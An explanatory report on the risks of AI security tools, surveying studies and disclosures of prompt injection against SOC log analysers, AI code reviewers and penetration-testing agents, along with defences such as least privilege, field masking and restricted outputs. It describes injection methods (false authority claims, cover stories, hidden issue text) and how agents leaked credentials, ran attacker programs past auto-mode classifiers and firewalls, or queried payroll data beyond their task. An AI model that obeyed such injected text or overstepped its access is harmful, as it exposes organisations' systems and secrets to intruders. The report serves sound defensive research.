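# Governing AI security tools so that they do not add to the risks they are bought to reduce

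## What AI security tools do and how they can be turned into a way in

An AI security tool is a product or agent that uses machine learning or a language model to find, assess or respond to threats to computer systems. These tools are usually used by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions and responds to them. A SOC works from logs, the running records of activity on computers, networks and cloud services. It also relies on endpoint software on each laptop or server, which reports what runs there and can cut the machine off from the network. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers the logs and raises an alert when something in them matches a rule.

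*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of security alerts a day, hardly any of which turn out to be real break-ins. That is the reason to hand the work to AI, but caution is needed because the tool reads text that attackers wrote, often while holding powerful passwords and keys. It therefore becomes part of the organisation's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or get into it.

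### One suspicious login

Suppose an employee's account signs in at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. In Microsoft's documented format, the log entry includes the connecting machine's network (IP) address, a city and country, the browser, the resource the person opened and a field explaining any risk rating. These details don't establish whether a thief has the password or the employee is on holiday. Microsoft's *Learn about the sign-in log activity details* warns that an IP address has no definitive connection with a physical place, because mobile providers and VPNs (services that route traffic through somewhere else) issue addresses from central pools that are often far from the device. Both a careful analyst and a tool can therefore misjudge this login even when the data is accurate.

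An agent, which is a language model that can call tools, run commands or change systems over several steps, may now work on the entry. Microsoft's Identity Risk Management Agent, which is in preview, examines the sign-ins that led Microsoft's detection software to mark a user as risky, writes a summary and recommends a remedy. An administrator has to approve the remedy, and Microsoft warns that the summaries may be incomplete or incorrect. The agent's permissions fit that role, since Microsoft lets it read risk detections, logs and user information and lists no right to change an account. In the example, the administrator reads the summary, agrees and disables the account. This is a containment action, a step that limits an intrusion.

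Blackpoint Cyber sells an agent that acts without waiting for approval on threats it rates as high-confidence. It does so in less than two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds, according to vendor figures reported in Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026). If a flagged login comes from an employee who really is on holiday, Microsoft's design, which waits for approval, takes an administrator a few minutes, while Blackpoint's could lock the employee out of their mail. But if the login comes from a thief with the password, waiting for approval gives the thief more time in the account.

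TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* describes a real case much like the example. In the summer of 2025, the security company Exabeam hired a remote worker who was a North Korean operative using a stolen identity. A threat-intelligence feed flagged his username at his first sign-in, and the response team isolated his laptop, though they wondered at first whether they had the wrong man. Separate alerts followed for files from a malicious site, an attempt to reach an outside VPN, and remote-desktop software. The company's AI agent, Nova, connected them, described the pattern as a precursor to a compromised insider, and suggested isolating the machine. By the article's own order of events, people had already done so, and Nova's contribution was to explain the alerts, although the headline credits AI with the catch. The account also comes from Exabeam's own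 executives.

### Four kinds of tool

The harm a mistake can do depends mostly on what the tool can do with its output. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, ranks systems by how much authority an operator grants them. For security work, a coarser division is enough, into tools that classify, tools that summarise and advise, tools that run code, and tools that change systems. One product may do several of these.

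A classifier labels activity as an attack or as harmless. When it labels harmless activity as an attack (a false positive), an analyst loses time. Labelling an attack as harmless is worse, because the closed alert may get no further review, letting the attack continue. Tsegai and colleagues measured how often this happens by replaying four days of recorded activity containing a multi-stage attack and giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. They tested five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, all of which required the model to search the logs itself before dismissing or escalating an alert. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

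Much of the problem was how the model handled searches that found nothing. In one arrangement, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking the model to review its own decisions did not help. In one arrangement, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a design in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. That cut the misses to 3.1% but raised the share of alerts sent to people to 18.4%, from between 8.5% and 14.0%. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two types of website scanning, so these percentages should not be applied to any product on sale. Still, the model made these errors during ordinary work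 on recorded logs.

Tools that summarise and advise do harm through the decisions of the people who read their output. The harm from a false statement in a summary depends on what the reader does because of it, and an omission can do more harm because nobody looks for what was left out. Frank Kim, a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training body, would automate log parsing and the removal of duplicate alerts. In *Securing AI to Benefit From AI*, he leaves people to determine an incident's scope, its attribution and the response, with AI assisting.

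AI code reviewers and penetration testers (tools that attack an organisation's own systems to find weak points) often run code. When they do, a wrong output is executed as a command, with any credentials the tool can reach, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity and open access. Some of these tools work inside a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases software. The credentials there may include those needed to publish the product, so a mistake can reach customers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that sets out to fix a bug and ends up inserting a backdoor.

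Tools that change systems isolate computers, disable accounts or rewrite access rules. Their errors cause outages or gaps in the defence before anyone has read a report. SentinelOne's Purple AI now investigates alerts, reaches verdicts and carries out responses, and customers decide in advance where it must stop for sign-off, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026). The company counts more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but that figure does not show how many of the verdicts were right.

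### What sets security tools apart

AI security tools have to read text that intruders leave behind, such as phishing emails, the names of malicious files, and the browser descriptions that unknown machines send when they log in. Attackers choose much of this text and can expect a defender's software to read it, whereas an AI office assistant mostly reads what colleagues wrote.

The tool also needs access to a wide range of data. Advait Patel's *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (2025) describes a typical "AI analyst" as a language model connected to the SIEM, the endpoint software and the ticketing system, with functions for running searches and triggering automated responses, and one or more service accounts with real permissions. Patel gives the example of a large financial firm whose tool, during a phishing investigation, queried personnel and payroll data to gather context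 on an employee. Nobody had approved the query or attacked the tool, which had a vague prompt and broad access. Patel does not name the firm, so the story is hard to check, but the cause he gives is an ordinary one, that pilot projects are given generous permissions which nobody later reduces.

Analysts may also trust a tool too much. Patel warns that people may stop questioning one that sounds authoritative. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. He adds that many organisations do not record whether a step was the AI's suggestion, a person's decision or fully automatic. Without that record, they may be unable to establish who or what made a decision after an incident.

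### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material that a model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to add text to that material. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing a screening model to approve it.

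SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software, but it has a reliable fix. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database executes them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the operator's instructions and the log lines in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark the log lines as data, or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be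 totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) took much the same position, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Later measurements show progress, but the problem remains unsolved. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as successful, an attack generally also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, which is often all a user looks at. The organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, since contestants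 could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with its own set of models and attacks, reports a higher average success rate, 19.6% of attack runs.

Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays that attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier still holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although defenders are getting much better at preventing specific cases.

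A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. That is less than the roughly 38% expected if the attempts were independent, but still a steep rise. This matters a good deal for a SOC because an intruder can write to a log far more than fifteen times.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy*, in which Norm Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named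 the billing file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

The compiler had worked as written. Hardy attributed the problem to its having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to express which one it was using. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. An AI agent can be in a closely similar position. An intruder who writes a log line is like the user who names a file, and the agent's right to disable accounts is like the compiler's licence.

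Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would use the user's token to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics. David C argues that no comparable solution exists inside a language model. Designers should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the model's tools, and should put the limits outside the model, in ordinary code that behaves the same way every time.

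The main such limit is least privilege, which means giving a tool only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Kim would give every agent its own identity, narrow credentials, an owner and an audit log, and would keep checking what the agent can do, since capability "often drifts faster than design". David C cites a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. Taken literally, this rule would leave a SOC agent with almost no privileges, because the text it processes so often comes from an intruder. A SOC can come closer to the rule by allowing the component that reads raw logs only to pass on a finding, and having a separate component with fixed checks decide whether to act. An attacker can still corrupt the finding, but cannot freely choose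 the action. Some products apply partial limits. Microsoft's agent for access policies, for instance, can create a new policy only in report-only mode and needs approval for the changes it suggests to existing ones.

### Four routes to harm and three questions

A security tool can cause the damage it was meant to prevent through manipulated input, most plainly in prompt injection. It can also do so through a supply-chain attack, in which the harm arrives through software or a supplier that the victim trusts, as it did for users of the security scanner Trivy. A model's resistance to injection does not protect against this kind of attack. Damage can also come from honest error combined with wide authority, as with the payroll query at Patel's financial firm. Locking out a traveller behind a VPN would be another example.

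The remaining route is a tool that is unavailable when the SOC needs it, because the service is down or because the underlying model refuses to handle malicious code. SentinelOne's product chief told Help Net Security that Purple AI investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in a single weekend. If the service failed on a Friday night, a customer who had come to rely on it would be left with uninvestigated alerts over the weekend.

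No single safeguard covers all four routes, so it helps to ask the same three questions in every case: what was tested, what could the tool reach, and who could stop it? Security chiefs already ask most of this. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposal for a SOC agent, lists five concerns they raise before authorising one: the cost of false positives, whether actions can be reversed, how to test containment safely, audit, and when a person must intervene. The list does not explicitly include what the tool can reach, although David C would begin there.

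A vendor's assurance that its tool has been tested is weak evidence. Blackpoint describes its agent as "rigorously validated", but a buyer still has to ask which attacks it was tested on, what its error rate was, and whether anyone tried to fool it. What a tool can reach depends on the permissions it actually holds, whatever its designers intended. Many organisations also have little in place to stop an agent that goes wrong. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in which 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it. Even with Microsoft's cautious identity agent, nobody can stop or pause a run once it begins, and a run over 100 users takes 10 to 15 minutes. That matters little while the agent can only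 read and recommend, but it would be a serious defect in an agent that could disable those 100 accounts.

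## Attackers' text in the logs that an AI analyst reads

A tool that can only read and recommend cannot lock anyone out, but it can still help an intruder by describing an attack as harmless. Any visitor to a company's website can try to make it do so by putting text meant for the tool in a web address they request or a username they try, because the server logs both.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how far an outsider can get by planting text in logs. Their attacker has no password or access to the internal network, and cannot alter a log after the server has written it. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs at some stage, but doesn't know its instructions. The model has no tools and can only label an entry, summarise it or recommend a response. A single request can carry both the attack and text meant to make it look harmless, and the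 defender's own logging delivers both to the model. An attacker who plants text in a web page or document has to wait for the victim's software to open it.

### The experiment

For each test, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious ones imitated common attacks such as SQL injection, scanning and logins with stolen passwords. A program added manipulative text to one field of every malicious entry, in a place where a visitor's own text would be logged. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then read the entries one at a time.

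The study tested four kinds of manipulation: blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitation of the log's own structure, and commands disguised as encoded data. It tested each against four levels of defence, the lowest being none. The second labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the last kept the labels but restricted the model's output to a few fixed verdicts or prewritten sentences. With three tasks (classifying, summarising and recommending a response), this made 48 conditions.

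Blunt commands never got a malicious entry classified as harmless, whatever the defence, and the disguised commands failed in every task. When malicious entries contained false claims of authority, the model without a defence labelled 68% of them harmless. Imitating the log's structure worked on only 17% of undefended classifications but corrupted 96% of undefended summaries. The corrupted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Hardly any stated outright that the entry was harmless, so a monitor that searches summaries for a "harmless" verdict would miss nearly all of them.

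Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a program whose responses they based on earlier research, and compared it with the real model. The simulation predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but none succeeded against the real model. A vendor who tests a product only with blunt commands is therefore testing the attack that the model resists best.

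### What the averages leave out

Averaged over all attack methods and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with restricted output, which Pandey and Bhujang call their strongest defence. Half of the results in that average come from two methods that almost never work. Without those two, the success rate fell from 50.5% to 23.5%. An attacker who has read the research would use whichever method works best on each task. The table gives the success rate of the best method in each case, calculated from Pandey and Bhujang's results.

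| Task | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and filter | Labels and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summary | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommendation | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Average of all methods and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Restricted output is the strongest defence on average, but not in every case. In classification, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time against restricted output and 15% of the time against labels alone, a gap well outside the sampling error of seven to nine points. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to the restriction applying after the model has read the false claim, which has by then changed how the model weighs the evidence. They did not test the filter and the restriction together, and the combination may work better than either alone.

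The attacker in this study also never sees the tool's verdict, so they cannot be sure which method works best against it and may choose badly.

### Hiding five entries

Most intrusions leave more than one trace, which helps the defender. Suppose an intruder has to hide five separate entries and each attempt succeeds 33% of the time. If the attempts are independent, all five succeed about 0.4% of the time (0.33^5), so a classifier that is fooled a third of the time would still catch nearly every intruder. With no defence, each attempt succeeds 68% of the time, and all five succeed about 15% of the time.

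The attempts may well not be independent, however. The manipulation worked on 33% of a varied set of entries, but the model's response to any one entry may be nearly fixed. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a model twice over the same 169 alerts and got identical verdicts, although Gemini 4 was less repeatable in other runs. In the extreme case, a third of attack types would always get through with the right text and the rest never would. An intruder whose five entries were all of one type would then hide all five a third of the time. The real chance of hiding all five lies between 0.4% and 33%, and an experiment that scores entries one at a time cannot narrow that range.

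Many tools read log entries in batches, so text in one entry can also affect how the tool judges the others. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, split manipulative text across several entries so that a filter checking each entry separately would find nothing wrong. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. When the tool writes one summary of the whole incident, the intruder has to get past only one judgement instead of five.

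### Plausible explanations

Blunt commands had already failed nine months earlier in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on IT operations agents that diagnose faults in running software. These agents read telemetry (the logs, performance measurements and request records that a system produces), then propose a repair or carry it out. The attackers could use only the target's public interface, through which they placed text in the telemetry that gave a false cause for a fault and a harmful repair: installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with known vulnerabilities, or weakening a security setting.

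In 180 trials across three applications, two agent designs and two models, the agent adopted the attacker's repair 90% of the time. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten standard injected commands, none succeeded, even in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those runs.

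These agents could run commands, but an attack counted as successful once the agent submitted the harmful repair as its answer, so the result is also relevant to tools that only give advice. A person reviewing the advice might not notice the problem, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact software version in use, which the attacker had not supplied. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI tools in a SOC, though they did not test one.

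Malware analysis shows a similar pattern. In 2025 Check Point Research found a malware sample containing a command to AI analysers, which a model recognised and refused. *ALIBI* (2026) describes a subtler approach, in which text inside a suspicious program presents it as a legitimate security component and gives innocent reasons for its suspicious functions. The model follows its own instructions and reasons coherently but reaches the wrong conclusion.

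### Newer models and working products

GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so results from it are weak evidence about a product built on a current model. In more recent tests, Canale simulated the systems of a large technology company, following Google's published descriptions of its own, and had Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or Gemini 4 decide which alerts analysts would see. Fixed commands in the logs again had almost no effect. They caused flash-lite to close one case wrongly and Gemini 4 none.

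Canale then used another language model as an attacker that could see each verdict and try again. The attacker succeeded with cover stories, which are plausible accounts of authorised work written into fields that an intruder controls. Flash-lite dismissed some attacks without a cover story. Of the rest, the attacker got 22% dismissed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. With Gemini 4, it got 17% dismissed at the first attempt, though that is only four of 24 cases, and three further attempts added nothing. The first-attempt figures are more realistic because real intruders seldom see the verdict. Telling the model to treat every field as data gives little protection here, because the model can treat a cover story as data and still be misled by it.

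In Canale's simulation, both models also missed attacks that carried no manipulative text. Placed after an ordinary detection system, they removed about 90% of its false alarms, but they also removed every alert for between 31% and 44% of the attacks it had detected. This range is close to the error rates that Tsegai and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

There is less evidence on commercial products. *Poisoning the SOC* (Seymour), a Salesforce poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, traced injected text through a working SIEM to the agents built on it. Its abstract lists suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the practical consequences but gives no success rates. SC Media reported a demonstration at the same conference against agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, though those agents can act as well as read. The choice of model matters a great deal. *LogJack*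 (Shah, 2026) found that debugging agents ran commands planted in cloud logs at rates from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. A buyer therefore needs to know which model a product uses and whether the vendor can change it without notice.

### Training the model to resist

In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model itself more resistant to attackers' text. They started from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles and then trains on the revisions. Their principles for security work require the model to take instructions only from analysts, refuse to run or reconstruct commands it finds in evidence, withhold credentials and network details, and never let the content of a log or file change its report of how serious the threat is.

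The model first trains on the revised answers. It then trains on pairs of answers to the same manipulated input and learns to prefer the answer that follows the principles over the one that breaks them. A further stage, called unlearning, makes known unsafe answers less likely. After deployment, testers keep attacking the system, and successful attacks lead to new principles and possibly to retraining. A filter also cleans the input before the model reads it.

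The average success rate across six kinds of attack fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, and the rate for manipulated logs fell from 87.3% to 4.2%. The rate was 7.9% for four kinds of attack absent from the training data. Accuracy on ordinary security tasks rose from 91.5% to 95.1%, but responses took about 23% longer. Filtering the input without this training left 45.8% of attacks successful and cut accuracy to 75.0%, because genuine security evidence often looks like an attack on the model.

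The advertised reduction of 94.7% compares the finished system with a model that had no safety training, which is not what a customer would otherwise buy. A fairer baseline is a model that ranks instructions by their source, and 36.0% of attacks succeeded against that. Ali and colleagues never name the base model, so nobody can repeat the test. They also give the same number, 51,750, for the training pairs and the test attacks without saying whether the two sets overlap. If they overlap, the 4.3% partly reflects memorization, and the 7.9% is the better guide. Even 7.9% would be too high for a tool that could close alerts with no other check, since an intruder can try many times.

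### Defences around the model

The other defences work outside the model and limit the effects of a wrong answer. For example, a visitor's request recorded in a log might contain an SQL injection attempt and a claim that the security team approved it.

The tool should start by marking where each field came from. The server wrote the time of the request, and the visitor wrote the web address and the browser description. Labelling the source is weak protection on its own, since attacks succeeded 75% of the time against labelled summaries. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a stricter version that removes the visitor's text. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a harmless marker through every public entry point, finds where it turns up in the telemetry, and builds a template for each kind of entry that contains it. Once the agent is in service, software uses the templates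 to replace visitor-written text with a neutral placeholder such as "User 12", always using the same placeholder for the same text. When Pasquini and colleagues reran their attacks, none succeeded. Text could still get through if the defender overlooked an entry point or an entry was too irregular for a template.

AIOpsShield relies on the fact that text from outsiders contributes little to diagnosing a fault, but in security work that text is often the evidence. With the visitor's words masked, a model could still detect that logins for one username had failed from hundreds of addresses, but it could not detect the SQL injection attempt. An ordinary detection rule could check the raw field and pass the model only its finding, such as a match with a known attack pattern. This would keep most of the protection but lose anything that no rule recognises.

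The tool should then restrict what the model can answer. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) tested an agent that investigates computers after a break-in, using evidence from a machine the attacker already controlled. When the request demanded a strict format, with a verdict, a confidence score, reasons and a list of suspicious items, the attacker managed to hide the evidence in 0% to 12% of trials, depending on the model. With looser requests, the rate reached 100% for one model. The strict-format rates are far below the 33% that Pandey and Bhujang measured, but Nakajima's strict request also set out the steps of the investigation and named the signs to look for, which may explain part of the difference. The results also show that least privilege only partly protects this kind of tool. A narrower role stopped attacks that made the agent run programs, but not attacks that hid evidence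 or cast suspicion on something innocent, because those need only permission to read.

A "harmless" verdict should also come with evidence. Pandey and Bhujang would require the model to cite the fields that support it, and would let the model recommend doing nothing only if software can check the grounds. Checking that the cited items exist is not enough. Canale's models had to cite the events behind each verdict and never invented one, yet they still dismissed a large share of real attacks. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34, writes that "a verdict is only ever as sound as the material beneath it". So the software should reject a harmless verdict that depends on something the visitor wrote. In the example, the tool should ignore the claim of approval unless it finds a matching record in a system that the visitor cannot write to, such as the company's own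 register of planned tests.

Finally, conventional rules should raise alerts that the model cannot suppress. Canale recommends an arrangement in which the detection system gives each alert a risk score before the model sees it. The most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only when it states high confidence. Over three simulated periods the system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 (80%) reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which missed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods it missed four attacks. When the automated attacker targeted seven of the attacks that depended on the model, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each intrusion had also raised another alert that the attacker could not influence.

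The confidence requirement is the weaker part of this arrangement. A small model that Canale trained for the same job gave the same high confidence with every answer, so the requirement blocked nothing. In one version, the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks left for it to judge. The alerts that bypassed the model were unaffected.

These results come from one author's simulation, which contains far more attacks than a real company would see. They also depend on the rules recognising the attack. On ten kinds of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, the whole system detected 14 of 81 cases, compared with 113 of 128 for the kinds he had used for tuning. Most of the unfamiliar attacks produced no alert for the model or a person to judge, so an organisation that adopts this design still needs people to search the logs for intrusions that the rules missed.

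## AI code reviewers and penetration testers hijacked by what they inspect

The models in those experiments mostly read logs and produced assessments. An AI code reviewer can often also run commands with access to the credentials in a build pipeline, and strangers can write to it directly. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue), and can write anything in the title and comments.

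### Credentials stolen through a pull request

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that prompt injection could make three AI agents reveal credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Anthropic's is a security tool that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, while the other two are general coding agents.

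The security reviewer reads a pull request's title along with its code. A title written by Guan led it to run commands on the pipeline's machine, collect credentials there, and publish them as a security finding or in the pipeline's log. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a demonstration in which the reviewer posted its own API key, the credential it uses to reach Anthropic's model, as a comment on the pull request. The attacker could read the key on GitHub, so they needed no server to receive it.

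The table traces the same path for each agent. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* is one source for the ways out.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Credential it could reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Its own API key and others on the machine | Review comment or pipeline log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Its own API key | Public comment on the issue |
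| Copilot agent | Text in an issue that GitHub's web page does not display | Credentials in its working environment | Code that the agent commits |

The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents needed no action from the project's owners, because the pipeline starts those agents automatically. Somebody did have to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would not have seen the hidden text.

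By default, GitHub withholds a pipeline's secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the project, which would have prevented part of this. But an AI reviewer needs an API key to reach its model, so a project that wants outsiders' contributions reviewed has to choose a setting that supplies secrets. A project that runs the reviewer only on its own members' pull requests is much less exposed.

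Copilot had the most protection. According to Guan's own account, carried by ThreatCluster, GitHub had added a filter on the agent's environment, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall to the defences in the model and its instructions. Guan got past all of them. A firewall gives little protection when data can leave through GitHub itself, which the agent has to reach to do its job.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid Guan's team $100 and blocked one system command. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Google's remedy is the weakest of these because the agent keeps the same tools, and Pandey and Bhujang found that telling a model to distrust its input reduced successful attacks but did not end them. Anthropic's remedy leaves the reviewer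 with many other commands. Guan would have allowed only the commands that a security review needs. He believes his attack would still work on Anthropic's reviewer with some changes, but he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.

### A security review that runs the attacker's program

A developer can run into the same problem without a build pipeline. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which opposes the rush to put AI into cyber defence, published a test of coding agents on the common security job of checking somebody else's code before using it. They added hostile files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked each agent to test its security. The agents ran the attacker's program on the machine they were working on.

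Milanov and Khlaaf tested the command-line version of Anthropic's Claude Code (four releases between 2.1.116 and 2.1.199) with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex (version 0.142.4) with GPT-5.5. They ran Claude Code in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In these modes, an AI classifier allows the agent's commands that it considers safe and blocks those it considers risky. Both companies offer the modes as a compromise between asking a person about every step and not asking at all. The attack depends on these modes, which the user has to switch on, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

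Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the hostile material for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected a mismatch that should have been a warning sign, but both still ran the program. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained a prompt injection, both answered no.

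The maintainer of another library had earlier planted a blunt command to delete code, and Claude Code stopped it. This fits the log experiments, where obvious commands mostly failed and plausible explanations often worked. A classifier trained to spot dangerous commands may not help much, because the later command looked like a normal part of the job.

The test has limits. AI Now reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate. Milanov and Khlaaf stopped once their program had run and did not try to steal anything or reach other machines. They did not test Claude Opus 5, which Schneier described as better at resisting prompt injection. The Hacker News knew of no real attack of this kind, but it reported that a related method, in which a fake bug report misled coding agents, succeeded 85% of the time in tests by the security company Tenet.

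The attack would be more serious where a company has automated the whole process. Some build pipelines download new versions of outside libraries as they appear, and a careful company might have an agent inspect each one for tampering. If an attacker had taken over a library, the inspection would run the attacker's program, even if the company then rejected the update.

Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it falls outside both companies' formal disclosure programmes. ITPro asked both companies for comment but had received no reply when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. The Hacker News told readers not to wait for a patch, because AI Now considers the weakness to be part of the design and expects attackers to find variations that work on any model.

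AI Now draws the wider conclusion from this that organisations should keep such agents out of cyber defence. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disagrees. He told Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that the weakness is specific to one flawed arrangement, in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it. The experiment supports him here because it tested only that arrangement, but it also shows that a better model is not enough to make the arrangement safe.

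### Penetration testers attacked by their targets

A penetration-testing agent is in a harder position than a code reviewer because it connects to systems that may be hostile. It is also instructed to exploit any weakness it finds, so running a strange command is part of its ordinary work. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested what happens when the target attacks the agent. They used CAI, a framework whose agents scan systems, exploit weaknesses and report them.

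Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning set up a web server hosting manipulative text and told a penetration-testing agent to examine it. In one example, the agent mistook the text for evidence of a vulnerability and prepared a command that would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, but the researchers stopped the command before it ran. In another, the agent sent the server the settings of the machine it was running on, including an API key. The researchers point out that the owner of a decoy server could collect keys from many security teams this way.

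Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 versions of the attack on CAI ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%), in about 20 seconds on average. They succeeded even though CAI already marked text from servers as data to analyse. The researchers think the marking may even have made the text more convincing, but they report no comparison with unmarked text.

They then added several defences:

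- an isolated container in which the agent can work
- a filter that looks for known attack patterns in what a server sends back
- a block on writing scripts that match such patterns
- further checks on incoming text and outgoing commands, some of them by another AI model

With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added about 12 thousandths of a second.

The result with the defences in place is much weaker evidence than the result without them. At least one filter looks for phrases from the researchers' own attacks, so the test mostly shows that the filters catch what they were built to catch. Nobody who knew how the defences worked tried to get past them. Canale's automated attacker did much better against one model when it could keep trying, and a similar attacker might do the same here. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile and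 expect new model abilities to create ways around it.

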